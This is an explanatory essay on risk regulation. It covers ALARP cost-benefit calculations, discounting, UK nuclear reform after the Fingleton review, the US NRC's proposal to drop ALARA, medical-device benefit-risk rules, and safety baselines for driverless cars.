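Any decision about a precaution implies a judgement about how much to spend to prevent a death, even if nobody states a figure. Eliminating the chemical-plant explosion would prevent an expected 0.005 deaths over 25 years, so a company that rejected a £50,000 system for doing so would be declining to spend £10 million per death prevented. Stating a value explicitly at least lets other people see the choice and object to it.

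### Costs and benefits in different years

The chemical-plant calculation gives a death prevented in 25 years the same weight as one prevented next year. Discounting gives later costs and benefits less weight. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) builds its standard rate of 3.5 percent a year from three parts: 0.5 percent for impatience, 1 percent for the risk of catastrophe, and 2 percent because people will probably be richer in future, so an extra pound will matter less to them.

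The Treasury leaves out the last part of the discount rate for effects on health and life, because an extra year of life does not become less valuable as incomes rise. That gives a rate of 1.5 percent. HSE reaches the same rate by assuming that the value of preventing a death rises with incomes, by about 2 percent a year, and discounting it at 3.5 percent. At these rates, £1,000 of ordinary cost in year 25 counts as £423 today, while £1,000 of prevented harm counts as £689.

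The plant's benefit of £9,283 over 25 years is about £371 a year. Discounted at 1.5 percent, the total is worth £7,694 today. At 3.5 percent, it would be worth £6,120.

Discounting lowers the benefit of a precaution, but it can still make the precaution harder to refuse because it also lowers future costs. Suppose a safety system costs £40,000 now and £60,000 to replace in year 20. Without discounting, the ratio of cost to benefit is £100,000 to £9,283, or 10.8, and a company using a factor of 10 could refuse. With discounting, the replacement counts as about £30,000 and the ratio falls to 9.1, so the company has to buy the system. HSE therefore expects a duty holder who refuses a precaution with large future costs to show that discounting would not reverse the decision.

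UKOPA says it discounts the cost of its slabs over 40 years, but it only divides the price by 40. If it treated the price as paid at the start and discounted the benefits at the Treasury's rates for health, the ratio of cost to benefit for the rural slabs would rise from 10.1 to about 13.5.

The discount rates are changing. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, recommended that the government use 3 percent for nearly everything, including health. They would account for the rising value of health separately, by increasing the benefit figures, perhaps by about 2 percent a year. Together, these changes would give health an effective rate of just under 1 percent and put the plant's benefit at about £8,200. According to the University of York (2026), the government cut the headline rate to 3 percent in November 2026 and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in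 full and five in part. HSE's checklist labels its rates as 2003 figures, so anyone preparing a safety case now should check them against the Treasury's new ones.

Some economists doubt that health should be discounted like money. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, Hayden Holmes points out that people cannot save or trade health, and that many would accept slightly worse health now for better health later in life.

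### How an error can overturn the answer

The likelihood of the accident is often the most uncertain input. HSE says estimates of it may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, because major accidents are too rare to provide much data.

Suppose the chemical company rejects a precaution that costs £150,000. The ratio of cost to benefit is 16, clearly above a disproportion factor of 10. But if the true likelihood of an explosion is 3 in 100,000 a year, the benefit is three times as large and the ratio is 5.4, so the company should have taken the precaution. HSE warns that inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that a ratio that exceeds the disproportion factor by less than this uncertainty is not compelling grounds for refusal. Unless the company has already used the most pessimistic value, a threefold uncertainty means the precaution would have to cost more than about £280,000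 before the case for refusing it was convincing.

The result for the rural pipeline is even more sensitive to the assumptions. With a value of £3 million per death instead of £2.5 million, the ratio for the slabs falls from 10.1 to about 8.5 and the operator has to lay them. Discounting instead raises the ratio to 13.5. UKOPA advises the operator to check that all the assumptions are cautious, and would then allow a decision against the slabs. By HSE's reasoning about threefold errors, neither 10.1 nor 13.5 would justify refusing to lay the slabs unless the operator had already assumed the worst plausible accident rate.

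A sensitivity analysis varies the uncertain inputs, separately or together, to see whether the decision changes. A company learns little by varying only the price of the equipment, which it already knows well.

### What the calculation may not do

HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as the only argument in an ALARP decision. The analysis cannot justify a risk above HSE's upper limits, a breach of a statutory duty or clearly poor engineering.

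A company also cannot use the calculation to avoid good practice unless its alternative is "demonstrated unequivocally to be at least as effective". This restriction seems reasonable because engineers often write standards after accidents that nobody had predicted, and an estimate of accident frequency could easily leave out the same kind of accident again.

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* (2026) reports that the government's revised appraisal manual rejects arbitrary thresholds for the ratio of benefits to costs and requires decision makers to consider effects that cannot be valued in money. ALARP still uses a threshold, but only to decide when a duty holder may refuse a precaution, so a company is free to spend more than the threshold requires.

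A 2025 review by ORR found that the rail industry does not test reasonable practicability consistently. A year later, ORR reported that RSSB had updated its cost-benefit guidance and calculation tool and launched an online course.

### Removing a precaution that is already there

Engineers call an argument "reverse ALARP" when it uses the cost-benefit calculation to justify removing a precaution rather than adding one. The duty holder compares the money saved by removing the precaution with the extra harm that would result, and claims that the cost of keeping it is grossly disproportionate.

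Suppose the chemical company installed a system that prevents the explosion, at a cost of £60,000 plus £1,200 a year to run. Over 25 years that comes to £90,000, which is 9.7 times the value of the harm prevented, so with a factor of 10 the company had to install it. Ten years later a new manager proposes switching it off. The £60,000 has already been spent, so switching it off would save only £1,200 a year, against £371 a year of prevented harm. The ratio is now 3.2, which makes the case for keeping the system stronger than the case for installing it was. The manager could make removal look justified only by changing something else in the calculation, for example by using a factor of 3.

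Another difference is that the owner in *Edwards* wanted to be excused from reducing an existing risk, whereas under reverse ALARP the company would expose its workers and neighbours to a risk they had been protected from, and would keep the savings. If it could do this whenever the cost-benefit calculation favoured it, it could remove several precautions one at a time, increasing the risk slightly each time.

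HSE says that relaxing precautions "will be exceptional". Its examples of exceptions are new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought, and a significant fall in the number of people at risk. In both cases the precaution has lost much of its benefit. HSE lets duty holders alter their precautions when circumstances change, provided the risk remains ALARP, so a company may replace an old alarm with a better one.

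An older plant may lawfully operate without precautions that a new plant would need, because fitting equipment to an existing plant often costs more and the equipment has fewer years in which to prevent harm. With five years left instead of 25, eliminating the explosion would be worth only £1,857, and at a factor of 10 the company could refuse any precaution costing more than £18,570. A company could exploit this by delaying a decision until the precaution no longer looked worthwhile. But a plant's age is a poor argument for removing equipment already in place, since the company has already paid to install it and the running costs end when the plant closes.

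## How far the balance should lean towards safety

A disproportion factor above 1 leans the rule towards safety by making a company pay more for some precautions than the prevented harm is worth. British judges have asked for this since *Edwards*, but a Supreme Court judge criticised the idea in 2011, and in 2025 a government review of nuclear regulation proposed dropping it. The United States is reconsidering a related rule on radiation.

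### Why pay more than the harm is worth

One reason to lean towards safety is that estimates of a precaution's value are uncertain. HSE says estimates of accident likelihood can be wrong by a factor of ten. Suppose an analyst values a precaution at £10,000, but the true value is equally likely to be £1,000 or £100,000. The average is £50,500, so a company that wanted good value over many such decisions should pay up to about five times the analyst's estimate. If the estimate could be wrong only by a factor of three, the average would be about 1.7 times the estimate.

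This supports a factor above 1, but only if the analyst's figure is a middle estimate. Many analysts already make pessimistic assumptions, and applying a factor of 10 as well would count the same uncertainty twice.

A second reason is that the company saves the money while its workers and neighbours bear the risk. With a factor of 1, a company may refuse to spend £10,001 to prevent £10,000 of harm to its neighbours. By this calculation society is £1 better off, but the company has saved £10,001 and the neighbours have lost £10,000. The company also does the calculation itself, and has an interest in making the benefit look small. A higher factor offsets some of this bias, although an independent check of the estimate would address it more directly.

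The argument is weaker when the public pays for the precaution. Britain's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) says excessive nuclear precautions raise prices for consumers and costs for taxpayers. Much of the industry is close to a monopoly and has little incentive to resist those costs. Households then pay for most of the extra safety, though people living near the plant still bear more of the risk than everyone else.

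The third reason is that major accidents do harm that the calculation leaves out. HSE's chemical-plant example counted only deaths and injuries. A similar calculation for the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011 would have left out the displacement of more than 100,000 people from their homes. A higher factor can stand in for such losses, but it applies equally to a device that prevents a meltdown and to a filter that slightly reduces routine emissions and prevents no evacuations. An analyst who can estimate the cost of an evacuation should add it to the benefit of preventing the accident and use a smaller factor. Where nobody can estimate the loss, a higher factor for major accidents seems a reasonable substitute.

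### Standards that only get stricter

Fingleton's main objection is that ALARP sometimes works as a "ratchet", with regulators and operators seeking ever lower risks even when the benefit is negligible. His leading example is a radiation target set by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

ONR has nine numerical targets, each with an upper and a lower value that correspond to the boundaries of HSE's tolerable zone. For people living near a plant, the lower value is 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year.

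ONR derives this figure from HSE's broadly acceptable risk of 1 in a million a year and the linear no-threshold model (LNT). LNT is the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk and that the risk rises in proportion to the dose. Under this model, the chance of a fatal cancer is 5 percent per sievert. Dividing 1 in a million by 5 percent gives 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv.

Fingleton calls the 0.02 mSv target overly conservative, because the average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. A transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. These comparisons do little to show that the target is too strict, since HSE's boundary concerns the risk that an industry adds to people's lives. If LNT is right, 0.02 mSv is the dose that matches the boundary HSE uses for other industries. Anyone who thinks the target is too strict must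 either doubt LNT at low doses or argue for a higher boundary at nuclear sites.

The target's history is better evidence of a ratchet. The regulator lowered its dose targets in 2006 because average doses in the industry had fallen, and it acknowledges that its risk estimates had not changed significantly. An operator that reduced its doses therefore helped create a stricter standard for the next plant.

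It is less clear that the gross disproportion test is the cause. According to Fingleton, the nuclear industry interprets the test as a factor of 10 at ONR's upper value and 1 at the lower one, so the test gives safety no extra weight once a dose is down to 0.02 mSv.

One of his own cases suggests another cause. During the British assessment of the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, its designers added expensive air filters that cut the annual dose from emissions by 0.0001 mSv, one ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If 10,000 people each avoided that dose for 60 years, the filters would prevent 0.003 deaths under LNT. At £5 million per death (the pipeline operators' £2.5 million, doubled as HSE does for cancer), the benefit is worth £15,000. Even with a factor of 10, the designers could have refused to spend more than £150,000.

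In another dispute over the same reactor, inspectors wanted to limit how high cranes could lift fuel, using a limit from a plant with a very different design. One suggested alternative was a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure. Fingleton describes the alternatives as grossly disproportionate, which means the existing test already ruled them out. ONR eventually accepted the original design, but only after considerable extra time and expense.

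Fingleton himself says that operators rarely put a figure on costs and often add a precaution because they expect that to be easier than arguing with the regulator. Operators who do argue can win under the existing law. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by pushing for proportionate earthquake protection at a new building. The ratchet seems real, but operators who calculated better and were more willing to defend their results would probably do more to stop it than a lower factor would.

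### Better uses for the money, and the cost of delay

At a factor of 10, a company may have to spend £25 million to prevent one death. The same money could prevent ten deaths if it were spent on projects that prevent one per £2.5 million. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, used similar reasoning in November 2026 when it called for a simpler approach to very low radiation doses, so that resources go where they provide "genuine protection".

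When a company skips a precaution, the savings usually go to its shareholders or customers rather than to health care. The objection that money spent on precautions could do more good elsewhere has more force when one public body pays for many precautions from the same budget. Fingleton notes that late safety improvements at a dockyard could affect safety at sea, while each duty holder is responsible only for the hazards it controls. He wants the Ministry of Defence to manage such risks together.

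Delay can also harm people. Fingleton estimates that each reactor at Hinkley Point C, a power station under construction in Somerset, will generate about 12 terawatt hours a year. Generating the same amount from gas would emit 4.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and burning gas also affects health. In an open letter to regulators and the industry in March 2026, the UK government wrote that delay "carries its own risks".

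That is true, but Fingleton doesn't estimate how many people the delays harm, or how much of the delay comes from safety precautions rather than planning, finance or construction. The emissions also depend on what generates the electricity in the meantime, because a reactor that replaces wind power saves much less carbon than one that replaces gas.

### Whose costs should count

HSE's rule against counting costs that fall on people other than the operator can determine whether a precaution is required. If a precaution delayed one Hinkley reactor by a month, gas plants might have to produce another terawatt hour and emit 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Counting those emissions at an assumed £100 a tonne would add £40 million to the cost of a precaution that might cost only £1 million to install.

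There is a good argument for counting those emissions, because they would do real harm. But an analyst who includes the wider costs of delay should also include the wider costs of an accident, such as evacuation and lost farmland. Counting only the costs of delay would bias the comparison against safety. A developer might also leave a precaution until late in construction, then cite the delay it would then cause as a reason to refuse it. HSE's approach to shutdown costs suggests ignoring any delay that earlier planning could have avoided.

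Fingleton says that regulators cannot consider the climate benefits of nuclear power in individual decisions, but that the government should consider them when it decides how much nuclear risk is tolerable. He quotes HSE's view that it would be "quite proper" for the government to do this. It seems better to make the argument at that level than in an individual safety case, because ministers are responsible for energy policy and a developer is not. But wider benefits would also count in individual decisions under his proposed legal test, which includes whether a precaution might prevent "a desirable activity" from taking place.

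### *Baker* and the proposal to drop "gross"

The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable" and does not mention gross disproportion. Fingleton found the case law inconsistent. In an early judgment, the test was only whether precautions were "disproportionate" to the risk, but some later judgments required "gross disproportion".

In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), a Supreme Court case about hearing loss among knitting workers, Lord Mance called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". He thought an employer only had to show that it did all that was reasonably practicable. A judge's comment generally binds lower courts only if the decision depended on it, and lawyers disagree about whether his is binding. HSE's guidance still uses gross disproportion.

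Fingleton's report of November 2025 made 47 recommendations, and three of them would change how ALARP works at nuclear sites:

- The government, instead of the regulators, would define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector. Regulators would treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless they had "strong and compelling reasons" not to.
- ONR and the Environment Agency would review their numerical targets and bring them into line with that definition and with international levels.
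- New regulations under the 1974 Act would replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". Decision makers would consider the nature of the hazard, its likelihood, the possible harm, the cost and difficulty of the precaution, official guidance, and the effect on desirable activities.

If "proportionate" meant a factor of 1, the most a company could be required to spend on a precaution would fall by 90 percent wherever it now uses a factor of 10. But Fingleton does not give a number or say how much weight each consideration should have, so operators and regulators could disagree about "proportionate" as much as they do about the old term.

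The presumption about low risks would also reverse part of the present law, which requires an operator to take a cheap precaution however small the risk. Under the presumption, a regulator would have needed strong and compelling reasons to act against the landlords who skipped gas safety checks, because the average risk from domestic gas was already broadly acceptable.

### What the government promised, and what it has done

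The UK government's response, *Building our nuclear nation* (March 2026), accepted all 47 recommendations in principle. The law firm Burges Salmon's *Building our nuclear nation* notes, however, that the government will not carry out all of them exactly as proposed. The difference is important for gross disproportion, because Fingleton wanted to replace the term, while the government promised to define it in legislation and maintain the present level of protection.

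The government also described the test backwards. It wrote that employers must take a precaution provided that the benefit is not "grossly disproportionate" to the cost. Read literally, that would excuse employers from taking a precaution whose benefit far exceeded its cost. This is presumably a drafting error, but the legislation will have to put cost and benefit in the right order.

The government promised an independent expert panel to define how HSE's terms for tolerable risk apply to nuclear sites, but ruled out changes to LNT, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework. This limits what the panel can change, because a risk of 1 in a million combined with LNT still gives a dose of 0.02 mSv. The panel could recommend a different boundary for nuclear sites, or tell inspectors and operators to stop treating the figure as a goal.

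Progress has been slow. The King's Speech of May 2026 announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill. In June, the minister Shanks said in a parliamentary answer, *Nuclear Power* (2026), that his department was working on the bill. In July, 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulation Bill* (2026), a commentary by barristers, found very little information about its contents. At the end of September, *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported a think tank's finding that only 10 of the 47 recommendations had made significant progress. Some clarifications, including the definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late.

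| Promise | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert panel's report on tolerable risk | June 2026 | Overdue, with no sign of publication |
| Consultation on defining "grossly disproportionate" | Summer 2026 | Overdue, with no sign of publication |
| Final decision on that definition | End of 2026 | No draft wording available |
| ONR's revised assessment principles | December 2026 | No sign of publication yet |
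| All reforms, if Parliament's timetable allows | End of 2027 | Still the government's target |

The last date comes from *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027* (Bradstock, 2026), which reported in November that the government would need to speed up to meet it. A panel chaired by Lord Vallance does exist, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026), but it oversees the reforms as a whole and is not the panel on tolerable risk.

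ONR has moved faster on matters that need no legislation. In February 2026 it welcomed nine principles that officials, regulators and industry had developed together for applying ALARP and the equivalent environmental rule (ONR, *Government regulators and industry unite on new efficient regulatory principles*, 2026). By September it had issued revised safety case guidance intended to produce "clearer and more proportionate" arguments, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). Later that month it published a policy on how inspectors use good practice, which emphasises that the law does not prescribe such practice. This policy addresses the crane dispute more directly than a new definition of gross disproportion would.

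The reforms may reach beyond nuclear power. 39 Essex Chambers point out that a new test under the 1974 Act could affect every high-hazard industry the Act covers. The government says it wants to help employers in the nuclear industry, but has not explained whether the definition would apply only to them. If it applies more widely, a review that did not examine chemical plants could change a chemical company's legal duties.

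Bolt (2026), writing for the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament in *Regulations & Accidents*, opposes the reforms and argues that cutting regulations will make the industry more dangerous, citing Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima. *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*, by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises the narrower concern that regulators may in future accept some risks that would now stop a licence application.

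ONR's independence is also in question. The government plans to let it consider economic growth, climate and national security in its decisions. Sponsorship of ONR was due to move to the energy department on 1 August 2026, according to its annual report (ONR, 2026). Fingleton had considered such a move but made no recommendation, after hearing concerns about placing the regulator under a department that promotes nuclear power.

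### The American proposal to drop ALARA

American nuclear operators must keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even below the legal limits. In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed removing this roughly 50-year-old requirement. Operators would still have to meet the dose limits. The pro-nuclear writer Epstein says in *To unleash nuclear, the NRC must reject LNT, not just ALARA* that they could weigh any further reduction against its cost. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* that some workers could also receive higher doses in special circumstances.

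The proposal followed a May 2025 order in which President Trump told the NRC to reconsider both ALARA and LNT, and to consider "determinate" limits, fixed levels below which doses would need no further reduction. The NRC proposed dropping ALARA but kept LNT. Reason's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Ignores Trump's Order To Revise Radiation Exposure Limits* (2026) quotes the NRC's explanation that LNT has limited accuracy at very low doses but that the agency has "not identified a suitable alternative model". The NRC also said that scientific evidence does not currently support a determinate limit.

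Supporters make the same complaint about ALARA that Fingleton makes about ALARP. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told Brumfiel that ALARA was "a fair idea" but in practice forced companies into increasingly strict measures. Yet ALARA's legal definition already requires operators to consider the economics of improvements in relation to their benefits, and it does not mention gross disproportion. If American standards kept tightening without that phrase, removing it from British law may not stop standards from tightening there.

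Many nuclear advocates think the NRC's proposal does not go far enough. The agency expects it to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. Epstein contrasts this with an estimate that abandoning LNT would save tens of billions of dollars through 2050, and wants dose limits up to 50 times higher. Devanney, in *Reconsidering LNT*, objects that the NRC defended the model without offering any data on radiation harm.

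The danger of higher limits depends on whether LNT is right. The American limit for the public is 1 mSv a year, which under LNT carries a risk of 1 in 20,000. Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have proposed 5 mSv, which would carry a risk of 1 in 4,000, two and a half times HSE's upper limit for the public. Epstein's highest figure would carry a risk of 1 in 400.

Critics of LNT reply that studies have generally found no statistically significant harm below about 100 mSv when people receive the dose slowly. But LNT predicts only about 5 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 people at that dose. If 200 in every 1,000 would die of cancer anyway, a study would need roughly 100,000 exposed people, and as many unexposed, to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A negative result from a smaller study is therefore weak evidence that the risk is zero.

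Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, argues that current standards underestimate the danger to workers and the public, and that regulators should tighten them significantly.

The NRC's position is open to objections from both sides because it keeps the model that gave ALARA its purpose, in which every dose carries some risk. Under that model, a cheap way to reduce a dose from 0.9 to 0.1 mSv is worth having even though both figures are within the limit. Operators allowed to weigh costs against benefits might still adopt it, but that depends largely on whether they must act on the result. The change was still a proposal at the end of August 2026.

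It could also affect Britain, which agreed in 2025 to share assessments of new reactors with the United States. Campaigners have asked what weaker American standards would mean for Sizewell B, a British plant that stores spent fuel in American casks. According to minutes published by the energy department (DESNZ, 2026), officials replied that ONR will assess the British arrangements and ensure that they reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable.

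## Weighing a system's benefits against its risks

ALARP and ALARA deal with how far to reduce a risk. They don't settle whether the system is worth the risk that remains. Suppose a fairground ride and a town's water-treatment plant each kill one person in 100 years on average, and no reasonable precaution would lower either figure. The residual risks are equal, but closing the water plant would do far more harm than closing the ride. A safety case for either therefore has to explain what benefits people get in return for the risk.

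A duty holder must take a cheap precaution even when a system's benefits are large, so it weighs those benefits late in the process. According to SCSC, designers should first try to meet the safety requirements by changing the design or the way people use the system. If this fails, the duty holder must argue that the remaining risk is not excessive. It must also show either that the risk is temporary and a later improvement will offset it, or that the risk is permanent and comes with other benefits.

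SCSC would let a duty holder accept an "unacceptable" risk for the sake of a system's benefits, although it prefers another solution. HSE allows this only for exceptional reasons. HSE's rule seems better, because an organisation that profits from a system will be inclined to judge that its benefits justify the risk.

### Benefit and risk for the same person

The comparison is easiest for a medical treatment that a patient can accept or refuse. Suppose 30 of every 100 people with a disease die within five years. With a new drug, 20 die of the disease and 2 die of side effects. Nobody knows beforehand who those two will be, so each patient who takes the drug lowers their own risk of death from 30 to 22 percent.

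Weighing benefits against risks becomes harder when a treatment lengthens life but makes it less pleasant. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the health service on which treatments to offer, combines the two effects in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. If a patient would live for one year at 0.8 without treatment and two years at 0.6 with it, the treatment adds 0.4 QALYs. NICE then compares this gain with the treatment's extra cost.

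Patients may reasonably disagree with the 0.6. Someone hoping to see a grandchild born, for example, might put up with a lot of nausea for the second year. Because the same person gets both the benefit and the harm, it makes sense for the health service to use the average when deciding what to offer, and to let each patient decide whether to accept it.

### Different people, same unit

SCSC gives the example of small airports in remote parts of Scotland, which are not open 24 hours a day. Some have a system for switching on the airfield lights remotely, so that an air ambulance can collect a patient who has had a stroke or heart attack. Some failures of this system could cause a crash. The justification for using it is that the flights save several lives a year, probably more than would be lost in crashes.

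This comparison does not show how the risk is spread between people. SCSC gives no crash figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the flights save three lives a year, and a lighting failure causes one crash in 100 years, which kills the patient and three crew. The crashes would then cause 0.04 deaths a year, so the flights would save 75 lives for each life lost. But if 20 crew members share the flying equally, each has a yearly risk of death of 1.5 in 1,000 from the lights alone, which is above HSE's upper limit for workers. The operator would therefore have to make the lights more reliable, even though the flights save far more people than they kill.

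The benefit also depends on what would happen without the system. If someone could drive to the airport and turn on the lights within 20 minutes, the remote switch saves only patients who would not have survived a 20-minute delay.

### Different units

In April 1977 the British transport secretary, William Rodgers, told Parliament that the speed limit on dual carriageways would go back up from 60 to 70 miles an hour. An MP asked whether more people would be killed and injured as a direct result. Rodgers accepted the point and replied, "We want to save life, but we like driving fast."

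Over a billion miles of driving, travelling at 70 mph instead of 60 saves about 2.4 million hours. If an hour is worth £10 and preventing a death is worth £2.5 million, the time saved is worth about 9.5 deaths, so the higher limit would be justified if it caused fewer additional deaths than that, leaving injuries aside. At £5 an hour, the break-even point falls to about 4.8 deaths, and crash data cannot be used to determine which value of time is right.

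The total also consists of very small savings, only 86 seconds per driver on a ten-mile journey, and it is not obvious that a hundred million of these are worth nine lives. An analyst who distrusts the conversion into money can report the hours and the deaths separately, so that ministers can see the trade-off.

### The procedure for medical devices

Medicine has the most developed rules for this kind of decision. Consider software that examines chest scans and alerts a radiologist when it finds signs of lung cancer. Under ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, the manufacturer would work through these steps:

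1. Define the intended use and any foreseeable misuse, such as a busy radiologist looking only at the scans that the software flags.
2. List the hazards, and estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm from each. A missed cancer delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy (removal of a tissue sample).
3. Compare each risk with acceptance criteria from the manufacturer's risk management plan.
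4. Reduce the risks that fail, if possible by changing the design. The next choice is a protective measure, and the last is warnings and training. Check that these changes do not create new risks.
5. If a risk still fails and further reduction is not practicable, examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it. If they do not, the manufacturer has to change the device or its intended use, or give it up.
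6. Judge the overall residual risk against the benefits, because several small risks can add up to a large one.
7. Collect information once hospitals are using the device, and reassess the risks when it reveals something new.

The standard does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and it requires a benefit-risk analysis of an individual risk only when that risk fails the manufacturer's criteria. The EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017 goes further by requiring every risk to be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. Manufacturers must also reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. Unlike ALARP, this rule does not mention cost, but the regulation takes account of the state of the art, so a manufacturer can cite what comparable devices achieve.

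The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) weighs a medical device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness. Under its guidance for high-risk and novel devices, reviewers consider the type, size, likelihood and duration of the benefits, and examine the harms in similar detail. For a diagnostic device, the harms include the consequences of wrong results. Reviewers also consider how uncertain the evidence is, what alternatives patients have and how much risk patients are willing to accept. A device for a fatal disease with no other treatment may therefore be approved despite risks that would rule out a device for a minor complaint.

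### Setting the alarm threshold

The cancer software gives each scan a score and alerts the radiologist when the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more cancers but causes more false alarms. The table uses invented results for 10,000 people, 100 of whom have cancer, and assumes that one false alarm in ten leads to a biopsy.

| Threshold | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms | Unnecessary biopsies |
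| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 80 | 20 | 200 | 20 |
| Medium | 90 | 10 | 600 | 60 |
| Low | 95 | 5 | 2,000 | 200 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium produces 40 extra false alarms for each additional cancer found, and lowering it from medium to low produces 280. Suppose early detection saves one cancer patient in four, and one biopsy in 1,000 is fatal. The low threshold then saves 1.25 more lives than the medium one but causes 0.14 more deaths from biopsies.

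The low threshold results in the fewest deaths, but it also means that another 1,400 healthy people hear they might have cancer and, if 15 percent of biopsies cause a collapsed lung, that there are 21 more collapsed lungs. Somebody has to decide how many collapsed lungs and frightened people are acceptable to save one life. The EU rule on reducing risks as far as possible cannot mean lowering the threshold indefinitely, because at some point the harm from extra false alarms outweighs the benefit of finding more cancers.

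A threshold that is too low for general screening could be right for a specialist clinic. If 1,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients have cancer, moving from the medium threshold to the low one would produce only about 25 extra false alarms for each additional cancer detected, assuming the software's error rates stay the same.

The table's figures also depend on radiologists acting on every alert. Radiologists who see 2,000 false alarms may start to dismiss correct alerts too. If they dismissed 6 percent of them at the low threshold, they would find about 89 cancers, fewer than at the medium threshold. The manufacturer therefore needs to test how well radiologists perform with the software, as well as the software alone.

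The benefit also depends on the baseline. If a hospital's radiologists already find 92 of the 100 cancers with 500 false alarms, replacing them with the software at its medium threshold would mean more missed cancers and more false alarms. In a clinic with no radiologist, the same software could find 90 cancers that doctors would otherwise discover much later.

### Which human driver?

Most arguments about driverless cars use human driving as the baseline. Germany adopted an early version of this test through the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a government-appointed group that included lawyers, philosophers and car-industry executives. It concluded that licensing automated vehicles is justifiable only if they promise less harm than human driving, "in other words a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, the commission held, technically unavoidable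 residual risks are no reason to keep the vehicles off the road.

The commission combined this test with a rule against offsetting victims against one another. A car may not sacrifice one person to save several others, but manufacturers may be able to justify programming that reduces the total number of injuries if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission compared this with vaccination, which is in everyone's interest beforehand even though it will harm a few people whom nobody can yet identify. By the same reasoning, a fleet that made passengers safer and cyclists less safe would be hard to defend, even if total injuries fell.

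Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more specific than Germany's test, which does not specify which human driver to compare against. The Act requires the government to write safety principles aimed at ensuring that the vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and that their use will make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The government published a draft, *Automated vehicles* (2026), for consultation in June 2026.

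Britain's law commissions had earlier proposed three possible baselines: a careful and competent driver, a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. Everyone who responded agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer. The June draft uses the careful and competent driver as a minimum, which is a higher standard than the average driver because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones.

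The draft has no numerical target. The government expects British trials to be too small to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term, and crash figures would arrive only after it had authorised a vehicle. The government therefore proposes to assess behaviour that examiners can test before launch, such as whether a car anticipates hazards, obeys temporary restrictions at roadworks and responds safely to the emergency services. But it assumes that vehicles which behave well in these tests will crash as rarely as careful drivers do, and it can confirm this only from experience on the road.

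### The case for not waiting

In 2017 Kalra and Groves, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, argued for a much lower safety threshold. They compared allowing driverless cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. Waiting did not lead to fewer deaths in the long term under any of the conditions they explored. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* summarises their finding that introducing the cars when they are just better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

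The argument depends on knowing that the cars are 10 percent safer, which is hard to establish by test-driving. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* had already shown that a fleet might need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate its reliability in terms of deaths and injuries.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* cites RAND's figure that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet with exactly that rate would average three deaths over that distance and have about a 5 percent chance of none. By a rough calculation, a fleet that really was 10 percent safer than that would have to drive about 25 billion miles to have even a 50 percent chance of proving it.

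A regulator in 2017 could therefore have accepted RAND's conclusion without being able to tell when the cars had met the condition. The evidence is now much better for one company, whose cars are well past the 10 percent mark on injuries.

### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes an ongoing comparison of them with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison group is everyone driving passenger vehicles on the same kinds of road in those areas, excluding freeways, with more weight given to the places where Waymo drives most.

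Waymo's cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused and injuries to anyone inside or outside the Waymo. Waymo's cars were involved in 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95 percent fewer than the about 58 expected of human drivers.

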